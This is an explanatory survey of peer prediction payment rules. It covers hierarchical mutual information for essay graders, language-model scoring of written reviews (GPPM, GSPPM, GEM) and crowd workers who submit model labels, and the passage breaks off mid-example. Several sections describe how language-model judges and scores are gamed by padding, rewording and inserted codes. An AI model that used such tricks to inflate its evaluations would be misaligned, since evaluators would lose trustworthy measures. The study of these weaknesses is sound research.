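Under plain mutual information, a grader who looks only at length and writing gets 0.9190 of a possible 0.9305, or almost 99% of the pay, without judging quality. Judging quality adds little information because graders often disagree about it (two careful graders agree on only 58% of essays) and because writing already predicts much of it.

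The skimmer still gets 0.0041 in the quality column. Two graders disagree about the writing on 18% of essays, so the skimmer's impression gives some information about the writing, and therefore about the quality, that Bob's does not. A careful grader gets 0.0115, 2.8 times as much, and the teacher can now pay a high rate for that column alone.

### Choosing the weights

Two of the ten graders work quickly. They need 1 point of effort to check an essay's length, 2 to check the writing as well and 5 to judge all three. The eight slower graders need 1, 4 and 10 points. Kong and Schoenebeck look for the cheapest weights that make the two quick graders judge quality. They arrive at almost zero for length, 0.5562 for writing and 423.8571 for quality, which give these payments:

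| What the grader looks at | Pay | Effort, quick graders | Effort, slow graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Almost 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Length and writing | 1.86 | 2 | 4 |
| Length, writing and quality | 5.00 | 5 | 10 |

The arithmetic is correct, since 423.8571 × 0.0115 is 4.87 and 0.5562 × 0.2259 adds 0.13. A quick grader who reads for quality earns just enough to cover her effort, while one who skims falls 0.14 short of covering hers. The slow graders do best by doing nothing and earn nothing, so the teacher pays 10 points an essay in total.

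The teacher would pay the same with any weight for quality from about 405 to 435, if the weight for writing falls from about 1.5 to zero over that range. If she wanted all ten graders to judge quality, she would need a weight for quality of about 870 and would pay 100 points an essay.

Paying for plain mutual information would cost far more. The teacher would have to multiply it by about 261 for the last 0.0115, which comes from quality, to cover the 3 extra points of effort a quick grader needs to judge quality. She would then pay each quick grader 243 points an essay, while the slow graders would skim and collect 240 each. The total would be about 2,400 points, most of it for agreement about length.

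### How a small error becomes a large payment

The high weight on quality also magnifies errors in the measured information. An error of 0.01 changes the pay by 4.2 points, almost as much as the 5 points of effort a quick grader spends judging quality.

The teacher may slightly misjudge her graders' accuracy. If they judge quality correctly 68% of the time instead of 70%, the information in the quality column falls from 0.0115 to 0.0081. Judging quality then earns a grader about 3.6 points, and even the quick graders stop doing it.

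Errors can also come from the reports. The teacher does not know the true probabilities and has to estimate them, and the usual estimate of mutual information is too high on average, since unrelated reports match in some patterns by chance. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the size of the excess as roughly

(r − 1) × (s − 1) ÷ 2n

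where r and s are the numbers of possible answers for the two graders and n is the number of tasks. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) finds that the usual estimate of conditional mutual information also errs upward.

Suppose that 100 essays fall into four equal groups by length and writing. A grader who decides quality by tossing a coin seems to share about 0.02 with Bob in each group of 25. At a weight of 424, her coin tosses earn her about 8.5 points an essay. All ten graders could do the same, though the teacher planned to spend 10 points in total. Careful graders receive the excess too, so the coin tosser does not earn more than they do on average, but the teacher is paying mostly for noise.

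The excess shrinks as the number of essays grows, but it takes about 270 essays to bring it down to 0.0074, the difference that judging quality makes. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe a typical course as having about 10 assignments, with three to six submissions to grade for each, so a student grades only 30 to 60 in all.

The teacher could subtract the expected excess from each payment, but Paninski (2003) found that estimates can remain biased after such corrections and that the usual confidence intervals greatly understate the error. Aznag and colleagues note that Shannon's mutual information has no unbiased estimator from any finite number of tasks.

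### Comparing essays that look alike

Kong and Schoenebeck therefore treat the scheme so far as a blueprint and derive rules from it that an organizer can run. The Multi-task Hierarchical Mutual Information Mechanism, or Multi-HMIM, uses the bonus-penalty score, so it does not have to estimate any probabilities:

1. Each grader receives at least two essays. For each one, she reports how closely she looked and what she concluded. She can also report signals for the other levels, including guesses.
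2. To score Alice's quality grades, the teacher picks an essay at random and collects all the essays for which other graders reported the same length and the same standard of writing.
3. She applies the bonus-penalty score within this group, so she compares grades for different essays only when those essays look alike.
4. The teacher multiplies the result by twice the weight for quality. She scores the writing reports in the same way among essays of the same length, and the length reports among all essays.

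Agreement that comes from the low-effort signals cancels out, because it is as common between reports on different essays in the group as between reports on the same essay.

In the running example, 70% of the long essays are good and 70% of the short ones are bad. If the teacher sorts the essays by length, two honest graders still match on 68% of shared essays, but they match on 53% of different ones instead of 50%. Their score falls from 0.18 to 0.15, and each nets 71 cents an essay instead of 85, because some of their agreement came from the connection between length and quality. Students who report length match on every essay in the group, shared or not, so they earn nothing.

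A student who reports length also earns nothing if her classmates are honest, where she used to earn 60 cents. As a result, reading pays better than reporting length until about 93% of the class reports length, compared with 11% under the ordinary bonus-penalty score.

In the three-signal example, the runnable rule needs a weight of about 56 for quality instead of 424, because it measures information on a different scale. But each comparison can only score 1, 0 or −1, so with this weight it pays a grader 111, 0 or −111 points, with an average of 6.8. A grader who judges quality scores 0.062 on average, and one who reports her opinion of the writing as her judgment of quality scores 0.035. Single scores typically vary by about 0.70 around these averages, so it would take about 700 comparisons for the difference to reach even one standard deviation of the noise. Kong and Schoenebeck assume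 that graders care only about their average pay, so their analysis doesn't account for this risk.

Sorting the essays also leaves less data for scoring quality grades. With four equally common groups, a student who grades five essays has fewer than two of them in the chosen group about 63% of the time, and then she earns nothing for her quality grades.

A handful of essays per group is enough only because the rule assumes that honest signals are positively correlated. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* proves that without such an assumption, an organizer needs at least twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, which means at least 10 for grades from one to five. A teacher who first sorts the essays by their cheap signals would need that many in each group she uses.

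### What the rule guarantees

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, under Multi-HMIM, honest reporting pays a grader best if the others report honestly or leave levels blank. They also prove that, if the weights are high enough, each grader does best to choose the level of effort that earns her the most after costs and to report what she finds, as long as she expects the others to do the same. She cannot do better by judging some essays carefully, skimming the rest and claiming to have judged them all carefully.

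The honesty guarantee is weak by itself. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that a flat fee also provides this kind of guarantee, since a grader who makes no effort and reports nothing has not lied.

The guarantee about effort holds only if at least two of each essay's graders find it worthwhile to judge quality, because a single quality grade would have no other to match. In the example, two of the ten graders are quick. If the teacher assigned three graders to each essay at random, an essay would get both quick ones only one time in 15. She would have to know who they are and assign them together, or pay enough to make the slow graders judge quality as well.

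The proof also doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which nobody judges quality. If only one grader judged it, that grader would have nothing to be compared with and would earn nothing for the extra effort. This equilibrium does less harm than the one in which everyone reports length for $2.50 an essay, because it pays so little. Careful graders prefer the honest equilibrium if the weights leave them a profit.

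The proof also assumes that a grader's opinion of the writing contains everything she knows about other graders' opinions of it. Kong and Schoenebeck's example breaks this condition. The table gives 0.2259 for the writing column when a grader has also judged quality and 0.2218 when she has not, so her judgment of quality helps predict what others think of the writing. Honest reporting is still her best choice in this example, because a grader who finds an essay well written but poor can expect another to call it well written 78% of the time. If opinions about the writing were noisier, she might do better to adjust her report.

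### Learning the levels from the reports

Multi-HMIM requires the teacher to know the levels and their order, but Kong and Schoenebeck also describe a version that infers both. Each grader judges a large number of essays in the same way and submits her list of answers, along with any lists she thinks a lazier grader would have produced, labeled however she likes. The organizer measures the mutual information between every pair of lists and clusters lists that share enough of it. If a grader's own answers and the lazier answers she supplied fall in different clusters, the organizer ranks the cluster with her own answers higher. To pay Alice, the organizer works out the clusters without her reports and then applies the level-by-level formula.

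Honest reporting is the best choice in this version whatever the other graders do, even if the organizer gets the clusters wrong. However, finding the right levels also requires that any two graders who look at the same thing share more information than two who look at different things.

The essay example fails this condition too. Two graders' judgments of quality share 0.0129, while one grader's judgment of quality shares 0.0185 with another's judgment of the writing. Quality judgments are so noisy that another grader's view of the writing predicts them better than another grader's view of the quality does. The organizer therefore could not set a threshold that grouped the quality lists together and kept the writing lists apart from them. The quality level would stay hidden in the essay example, even though the scheme is meant for tasks of this kind.

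The analysis also assumes that each grader judges an infinite number of tasks. Kong and Schoenebeck leave open how many would do in practice.

They offer a third version for a single question, such as the one about Africa. Raters answer, forecast how others will answer at each level, and earn more for accurate forecasts. A rater who has looked up the answer can forecast both the experts and the guessers, so she earns more than someone who can forecast only the guessers. This version assumes that raters who give the same answer hold the same beliefs about everyone else.

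### Can experts predict everyone else's mistakes?

No one appears to have tested these payment rules on people. Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, noted that the 2018 framework had not been validated empirically and was difficult to test, because it requires people either to do many tasks or to report whole probability distributions. They tested the idea behind it more simply, by asking volunteers and online workers 152 questions about mathematics, the game of Go, general knowledge and Chinese pronunciation. Each person gave their own answer and guessed what others would say.

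The researchers ranked the answers on the principle that people who think further can predict the mistakes of those who don't, but not the other way round. The top-ranked answer was correct for 134 questions, while the most common answer was correct for 116. One question asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls around another with three times its radius. Of the 217 answers the researchers counted, 134 were 3 and only 16 were 4, the correct answer, but the method ranked 4 first.

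Answers to a well-known probability puzzle about a taxicab partly support the assumption that experts know what others will say. People who got the right answer, 41%, predicted the common mistake of 80%, but not the rarer mistakes of 12% and 20%, which the people who answered 80% did predict. Kong and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that experts can predict everyone below them.

Skilled essay graders may have the same blind spot. They can easily see that an essay is long, but they may not think of the student who reads only the conclusion. Payments in the study did not depend on the predictions, so the study also doesn't show how people would report if money were at stake.

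### Features missing from the list

The rule takes away the reward only for the features the teacher has listed. In the running example, suppose she sorts the essays into long and short. Suppose also that clean spelling matches quality on 70% of the essays, is unrelated to length among essays of the same quality, and is obvious to every student. This is what a class can earn in different ways:

| What every student does | Match, same essay | Match, different essays of similar length | Score | Pay minus effort |
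|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 68% | 53% | 0.15 | $0.71 |
| Calls the longer half "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 | $0 |
| Calls the longest quarter "good" | 100% | 75% | 0.25 | $1.25 |
| Calls essays with clean spelling "good" | 100% | 51% | 0.49 | $2.44 |
| Goes by the letters in the title | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | $2.50 |

If the teacher records only whether an essay is long or short, students can still coordinate on length by agreeing about which of the long essays are very long. Frongillo and colleagues stress that an essay contains much more than a few yes-or-no signals. Students can still coordinate on any detail finer than the teacher's categories. With ten equal bands of length instead of two, students who used a single length cutoff would earn at most 25 cents. But a class with 200 essays would then have only 20 in each band, and even fewer in each group if the teacher also sorted by writing.

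Spelling is the more serious problem, since students could switch to it without discussing it. Reading stops being the better choice once about 9% of the class grades by spelling, compared with 11% for length before the teacher began sorting. The teacher can also sort by spelling, but students can then switch to references or paragraphing, and each added feature divides the essays into smaller groups.

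Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that the rule breaks down if graders collude on a seemingly irrelevant feature, such as "the third letter of the third word". A careful grader outside the group would not know that the others were reporting it, so the key assumption fails. Because the rule pays so much for quality, this collusion is very profitable. In the three-signal example, suppose that all ten graders call an essay good whenever the letter falls in an agreed half of the alphabet, and that half the essays qualify. After sorting by length and writing, their reports share 0.6931 nats of information, about 60 times as much as honest judgments of quality. At a weight of 424, each grader earns 294 points an essay, compared with 5 for an honest grader.

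One way to avoid drawing up a list is to observe what people notice at a glance. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest giving some graders only 15 seconds for an essay and paying the others for what they add to the quick reports. They also suggest using machine learning to obtain the low-effort signals, and later work does this. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) sorts written reviews according to a summary, and other work sorts crowd workers' answers according to a language model's labels.

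Graders with 15 seconds would probably notice features such as length, spelling and formatting, including some the teacher had not thought of. They would not report the third letter of the third word unless they knew that students had agreed on it. If they did report it, the sorting would cancel the reward, so those students would have good reason not to tell the graders.

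## Written reviews scored for what a summary does not already say

Written reviews of papers or restaurants rarely use the same words, so an organizer cannot score them by counting how often they match. A language model can instead estimate how likely one review is, given another. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, uses these estimates to pay a reviewer according to how well her review predicts someone else's review of the same thing.

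### Predicting one review from another

The original peer prediction rule, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, works in a similar way. The organizer uses Alice's report to calculate the probability of each report Bob could give, then pays Alice the logarithm of the probability of the one he actually gives. If Bob is honest, an honest report from Alice gives the most accurate prediction and pays her best on average. But the organizer must know beforehand how reports are related. Multi-task rules estimate this from the reports, which is practical when each report is one of a few grades but not when it is free text.

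Lu and colleagues have a language model make the prediction instead. They call this the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GPPM:

Alice's score = log P(Bob's review | Alice's review)

The organizer tells the model that it is the second reviewer of a paper, shows it Alice's review, and forces it to produce Bob's review piece by piece. Multiplying the probabilities it gives the pieces yields the probability of the whole review. If the organizer cannot see a model's probabilities, the model can split Bob's review into separate judgments and rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly Alice's review contradicts or supports each one. One paper and two reviewers are enough, because the model has already learned from other texts how reviews tend to be related.

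### Reviewers who read only the introduction

A reviewer can save effort by judging a paper by how well its introduction tells the story. Her review will still mention the topic, the method and the main claims, which helps the model predict a careful review of the same paper. If two reviewers do this, their reviews predict each other well because they draw on the same few pages.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GSPPM. The model also reads a synopsis of the paper, such as the abstract, before it predicts Bob's review:

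Alice's score = log P(Bob's review | Alice's review, synopsis)

If Alice's review only repeats the abstract, it gives the model no new information. The idea of scoring only new information comes from Kong and Schoenebeck's payments by conditional mutual information, but their rule requires graders to report an essay's length and writing as well as its quality. Here the organizer already has the abstract, and the model forecasts what other reviewers will say, so reviewers only have to write their reviews.

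### When both reviewers skim

GPPM and GSPPM do not subtract what the model could have predicted without Alice. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, do. Their score is called GEM, for Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, and GEM-S is the version with a synopsis:

GEM = log P(Bob's review | Alice's review) − log P(Bob's review)

GEM-S = log P(Bob's review | Alice's review, synopsis) − log P(Bob's review | synopsis)

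An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose a careful review makes one remark that anyone could take from the abstract and one that requires close reading, while a skimmer's review makes two remarks from the abstract. At first the model gives every remark a 1% chance. Once it has seen the abstract, or a review that draws on it, it gives each remark from the abstract a 50% chance. It gives the close-reading remark 20% if it has seen a careful review and 1% otherwise. With natural logarithms, Alice's scores are:

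| What Alice does | What Bob does | GPPM | GSPPM | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes nothing | Reads carefully | −9.2 | −5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Skims | Reads carefully | −5.3 | −5.3 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Reads carefully | Reads carefully | −2.3 | −2.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Skims | Skims | −1.4 | −1.4 | 7.8 | 0 |

If Bob reads carefully, skimming earns Alice 3.9 points more than writing nothing under GPPM, but no more than writing nothing under GSPPM. Careful reading earns her 3.0 points more than skimming under both mechanisms. Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the case where a skimmer knows exactly what the synopsis contains.

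Their guarantee assumes that Bob reads carefully. If both reviewers skim, GPPM and GSPPM pay them more than they would pay two careful reviewers, because skimmed reviews are easier to predict. Lu and colleagues point out that subtracting a term Alice cannot influence leaves her incentives unchanged. That is true when she decides alone, but the subtraction changes which equilibrium pays best. Only GEM-S pays two skimmers nothing, but skimming is still an equilibrium under it, because a careful Alice would also score zero if Bob's review contained nothing beyond the abstract.

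The guarantee also weakens as the model's predictions get worse. Lu and colleagues prove that a reviewer can gain at most the pay rate times the prediction error by departing from careful, honest work. Suppose careful reading in the example takes effort equivalent to $35. GSPPM then has to pay about $12 a point to make reading better than writing nothing, and with a prediction error of half a point, a reviewer could gain up to $6 by shirking.

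The synopsis removes the reward only for what it contains. A reviewer who reads the introduction and glances at the figures learns more than the abstract contains, and she still earns something for it. Reviewers are also still rewarded for mentioning typos or the number of experiments, or for sharing a writing style. The organizer could use a longer synopsis, but not the whole paper. GEM's theory assumes that two reviews are related only through the paper, so a perfect predictor given the whole paper as the synopsis would score every review zero.

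### Tests on restaurant and conference reviews

Lu and colleagues tested GPPM on 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants and on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2020. They chose 2020 because reviewers rarely used language models then. In each trial they took two reviews of the same item, replaced one with a worse version, and measured how far its score fell.

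The experiments made reviews worse by swapping in a review of a different item, deleting every other sentence, or deleting every other judgment from a condensed version. The average score fell in every case, and GPPM detected swapped reviews much more reliably than a rule that used only the numerical ratings. The result was weakest for Yelp reviews with judgments deleted, when the organizer used the model's probabilities. In some settings, especially on Yelp, the worse version scored higher in almost half of the individual trials.

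For the conference papers, the researchers also replaced the human review with one by GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5, each of which had read the paper. GSPPM used the abstract as its synopsis. They did not test GSPPM on Yelp, where they had no suitable synopsis. The shares in the last two columns are estimates from the average drop and its spread, since Lu and colleagues found that the differences roughly follow a bell curve.

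| Replacement | Average drop, GPPM | Average drop, GSPPM | Human review scores higher, GPPM | Human review scores higher, GSPPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 review | 10.0 | 9.2 | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4 review | 2.9 | 5.4 | 56% | 64% |

The synopsis helps, but a reviewer who submitted GPT-4's text would still have outscored a human about a third of the time. The test also assumes that human reviews are better than machine-written ones, which is a less safe assumption now. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had recent models assess 908 review comments that two experts had also assessed. On three questions about each comment, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 88%, 57% and 86% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 86%, 60% and 88%. Assessing comments is a different task from writing them, but a low score for a machine-written review may no longer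 show that the mechanism works.

In all these trials, the other review was a careful one by a human. The trials therefore test whether a single reviewer who shirks loses money, but not what happens when most reviewers take the same shortcut.

### Stripping out style

Two reviews can also predict each other because they share vocabulary or sentence structure. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite every review in a standard form before scoring it, and GEM does the same. GPT-4o turns each opinion into a line that begins with "The reviewer" followed by "appreciates," "criticizes," "questions" or "suggests," and leaves out details of the paper's content. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, then calculates the probabilities.

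This also removes some substance. If a reviewer finds the exact step where a proof fails, her review might be reduced to a line saying that she criticizes the proof, which someone who only skimmed the paper could have guessed.

Xu and colleagues tested GEM on reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023. They had language models reword the human reviews without changing the meaning, and lengthened reviews by adding the same empty sentences to each section. They also had Claude 3 Sonnet write reviews from the abstract alone. For comparison, they had GPT-4o grade the reviews directly. The table gives the average change in score, in standard deviations. With a good measure, scores should fall in the first two rows and not rise in the others.

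| Change to the review | GPT-4o grading directly | GEM | GEM-S | GEM, Llama 3.2 rewriting | GEM-S, Llama 3.2 rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.57 | −0.55 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
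| Lengthened with empty sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-4o rated reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had presumably read the paper. GEM-S penalized the abstract-only reviews three times as much as GEM did, which is the best direct evidence that conditioning on a synopsis discourages skimming.

The last two columns give results with Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o putting the reviews into standard form. Lengthening a review or having Llama 3.1 reword it raised its score about as much as when GPT-4o graded directly. Resistance to padding and rewording therefore depends on how well the model cleans up the text as well as on the formula. Xu and colleagues expect better models to do this better. They also report a version of GEM without the standardizing step, but its figures for rewording and lengthening are identical to those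 for deleted sentences and abstract-only reviews, probably because of a copying error. This makes the step's contribution hard to measure.

They also compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 reviews that students had written of each other's project proposals. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o grading directly, although GPT-4o was the easiest to fool. When Llama 3.2 did the rewriting, GEM's correlation fell to 0.27.

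### The choice of synopsis

Xu and colleagues then used the scores to rank language models by their reviews of the ICLR papers, with human reviews as the standard. Several large models beat the average human reviewer, both under GEM and when the abstract was the synopsis. When the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated, human reviewers ranked first.

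Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat a paper's claims and admitted limitations, while people save effort by leaving out what is obvious. Claude 3 Opus scored 25.8 with no synopsis, 11.5 with the abstract and 5.9 with the longer synopsis, so more than three quarters of its original score came from material that is easy to extract. Gemini Pro fell from 14.7 to 4.1 to −0.3. An organizer who paid reviewers this way would have to decide whether repeating a paper's stated limitations is useful work, because that decision determines who earns the most.

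GPT-4o wrote the list of author-stated points, put all the reviews into standard form, and was one of the models ranked, which could distort the results. If its list contains the points GPT-4o tends to notice, its own reviews lose credit for them, while a model that picks up a different claim from the paper gets credit for it as an original point. Such errors would be harder to spot if one model both wrote the synopsis and calculated the score, because a point it missed in the paper might also score as surprising in a review. The abstract avoids this problem because the authors write it. As a partial check, Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 for the rewriting, and the rankings of the models stayed similar, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89.

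### Tests with newer models

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, object to dividing the work between models. They argue that it is hard to prove anything about how the whole system responds to manipulation when one step cleans up the text and another scores it. They prefer a single model that scores every text in the same way, though their method does not involve writing a synopsis.

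One test of GPPM and a score like GEM, both without a synopsis, used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini produced translations, summaries and conference reviews under about 30 different instructions, some asking for faithful work and others for lazy or misleading work. In all ten datasets, both scores were higher on average for the texts that preserved information.

Two faithful reviews of a paper should score higher together than a faithful review paired with a lazy or misleading one. In single comparisons of reviews for 100 ICLR 2023 papers, this happened 48% of the time under the GEM-style score, 42% under GPPM, and 54% under Robertson and Koyejo's own method. None did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The faithful reviews apparently had little more in common with each other than with the lazy or misleading ones.

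Robertson and Koyejo also inserted short codes at regular intervals into summaries of Reddit posts. They computed the codes from the context, apparently the post itself, in which case all summaries of one post would carry the same codes. This is close to students grading an essay by the letters in its title. As expected, both scores rose, GPPM's more, although the summaries contained no more information about the post. The GEM-style score ranked faithful pairs higher 69% of the time without the codes and 55% of the time with them. They did not test people or models that deliberately add as much detail from the source as they can, useful or not, to increase the overlap with others.

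Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared these methods on seven datasets, including reviews from ICLR 2026. Language models that graded directly again agreed best with human ratings, and again gave higher scores to texts that had changed without becoming more informative. Scores based on mutual information were less affected by such changes. The most robust was a new score that splits Bob's review into separate claims, asks a language model whether Alice's review supports each one, and subtracts the support her review gives to claims from a review of an unrelated paper.

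This is the bonus-penalty score applied to sentences. A remark that fits any paper, such as a request for more experiments, earns a bonus and an equal penalty. But a remark about this paper's topic earns a bonus and no penalty, even if Alice took it from the abstract. So comparing with an unrelated paper does not remove the need for the synopsis.

Xu, Lu and colleagues also prove that no manipulation from a given set can raise the average score by more than twice the largest estimation error over that set. They call keeping this error small a strong condition, because the model has to be accurate on manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones. Their manipulations alter one text at a time by rewording it, padding it or shifting its tone, so the test does not cover reviewers who coordinate.

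### When the other reviews are machine-written

The reviews GEM uses for comparison do not have to be excellent, but they must contain original human judgment. Xu and colleagues concede that if every reviewer submitted a review by GPT-4o, the method could give GPT-4o the highest score. Those reviewers would be like a class that grades by essay length, because they would share a signal that takes them no effort to obtain.

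Conferences cannot easily prevent this. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), an experiment and survey at ICML, another machine learning conference, concludes that rules on reviewers' use of language models are hard to enforce, particularly when organizers try to detect violations afterwards. An organizer could add a machine-written review to the synopsis so that similar reviews would earn little, but she would have to guess which model the reviewers use and what they ask it.

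## Crowd workers who submit a language model's labels

A crowd worker asked whether a comment is toxic, or which of two chatbot answers is better, can paste the task into a language model and submit the label it returns. This takes almost no effort, and other workers who do the same will mostly get the same label. A label also has no writing style that might reveal that it came from a model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the organizer label the tasks with a model too, and score workers only for agreement that the model's labels do not explain.

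A language model's label can be a good guide to what careful people think, whereas essay length is a rough guide to quality. In a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels shared more information with an expert's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. Under an ordinary peer prediction rule, a worker among honest experts would therefore have earned more by submitting GPT-4's labels than by judging carefully herself.

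### How many workers use a model

The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, and this share did not rise over the three years. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but 5% of them made 64% of the assisted submissions.

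All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the figure may be too high for Prolific as a whole. It may also be too low, because three quarters of the workers used other AI services as well, and the researchers did not collect those histories. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help with a study.

Figures are much higher on other platforms and tasks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using a model, which came to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. This method cannot prove that anyone used a model, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

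Xu and Malkin also cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model to summarize texts. The task in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) was similar, summarizing scientific abstracts, and was chosen because it is laborious for people and easy for a model. Such estimates measure model use where the temptation is strong, whereas the 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen machine-written ones.

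A share of 1% would be far too small to draw other workers into copying in the running example, where a class drifts toward reporting length once about 11% of it does so. But the Prolific workers had no bonus for agreeing with each other. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose chats showed that the study prohibited AI. If pay depended on agreement, workers would have another reason to copy.

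About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other fixed answers. Prolific's detector for AI assistance screens only open-ended questions, so it doesn't cover the kind of data that Zhang and colleagues' method is meant for.

### Comparing tasks that got the same label

Their method, the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism, works as follows:

1. The organizer has a language model label the tasks, or a sample of them.
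2. She sorts the tasks by the model's label. If the question is whether a comment is toxic, one group holds the comments the model labeled toxic and the other holds the rest.
3. She scores the workers by Correlated Agreement within each group, so the penalty always comes from two tasks that the model labeled alike.
4. She averages each worker's scores from the groups according to each group's share of all tasks.

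The idea comes from Kong and Schoenebeck's payments for each level of effort, but here the organizer does not have to rank the signals or ask workers to report the one that takes little effort. Zhang and colleagues use the score to find workers who copy and to judge the quality of a dataset, and it could also serve as a payment rule.

Suppose half the comments are toxic, and a careful worker has the same accuracy (80%), effort and pay as in the running example. The language model is also right on 80% of the comments, its mistakes are unrelated to the workers', and it always gives the same comment the same label.

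Among the comments that the model labels toxic, a careful worker calls 68% toxic (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two careful workers match on 68% of shared comments and on 56.5% of pairs of different comments in this group (0.68² + 0.32²), so they score the difference, 0.115. A copier calls every comment in this group toxic, so she has a 68% chance of matching a careful worker whether they label the same comment or different ones, and she scores zero.

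| What Alice does | What the others do | Ordinary score | Pay minus effort | Score after sorting | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | Judge carefully | 0.18 | $0.85 | 0.115 | $0.53 |
| Copies the model | Judge carefully | 0.18 | $0.90 | 0 | $0 |
| Judges carefully | Copy the model | 0.18 | $0.85 | 0 | −$0.05 |
| Copies the model | Copy the model | 0.50 | $2.50 | 0 | $0 |

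Under the ordinary score, a worker who copies the model's labels while everyone else works carefully earns the same as they do without the effort, so careful work is not an equilibrium at any rate of pay. After sorting, careful work pays more than copying until about 91% of workers copy. Everyone copying is still an equilibrium, because a lone careful worker has nobody to agree with, but the copiers earn nothing.

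The result depends on which model the organizer uses. Suppose the workers all copy one other model that is also right on 80% of the comments but makes unrelated mistakes. Sorting by the organizer's model then removes only a small part of their agreement, and they score 0.435, almost four times as much as careful workers. Real models share many mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller.

If the organizer does not know which model the workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest labeling the tasks with several models, scoring each worker against each set of labels, and keeping her lowest score. A careful worker should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly when the organizer's labels come from the model she used. This worked in a test where each copier used one of two models and the organizer had labels from both. If every copier used a different model, their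 labels would agree less, and ordinary outlier detection would catch them.

### Conditions against copying and blending

A language model often gives different labels when run twice on the same task. A copier's labels therefore differ from the organizer's on some tasks, and part of the agreement between copiers remains after the sorting. Zhang and colleagues prove how much can remain before careful work stops getting the highest score. This limit depends on how workers use the model.

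A worker might do some tasks carefully and submit a guess, a fixed answer or the model's label on the rest. The weak condition is enough to deter this. It requires that, among tasks the organizer's model labels the same way, two careful judgments share more information than two copied labels do, and more than a careful judgment shares with a copied label.

In the example, suppose that each run of the model departs at random from its usual label on 10% of the comments. Two careful workers then score 0.139, two copiers score 0.115, and a copier paired with a careful worker scores 0.052, so the weak condition holds narrowly. Zhang and colleagues leave the cost of effort out of this comparison. If effort costs 5 cents a comment, a careful crowd earns more than a copying crowd after that cost only when the organizer pays more than about $2.14 per unit of score.

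A worker might instead make her own judgment, look up the model's label and blend the two. Two strong conditions rule out any large gain from this. Once the organizer's label is known, a worker's model label must reveal almost nothing more about the right answer. Two workers' model labels must also be almost unrelated to each other, given the organizer's label and the right answer. The most that any strategy can then gain over honest work is

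(b + 2a) × k² + 2a × k³

where k is the number of possible answers, a is the largest relationship left between a worker's model label and the right answer, and b is the largest one left between two workers' model labels. The relationships are differences in probability, and the formula assumes that a is the same for both workers.

This guarantee is weak unless almost nothing is left over. When there are two possible answers, and a and b are both one percentage point, the limit is 0.28, about twice what careful workers score in the example. With five answers, the limit is 3.25, although no score can exceed 1.

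### How blending can beat honesty

To show that the strong conditions are needed, Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which blending pays. It can be put in terms of two workers labeling comments, with the same pattern in every group:

- Alice judges 20% of the comments toxic, and Bob agrees about all of them.
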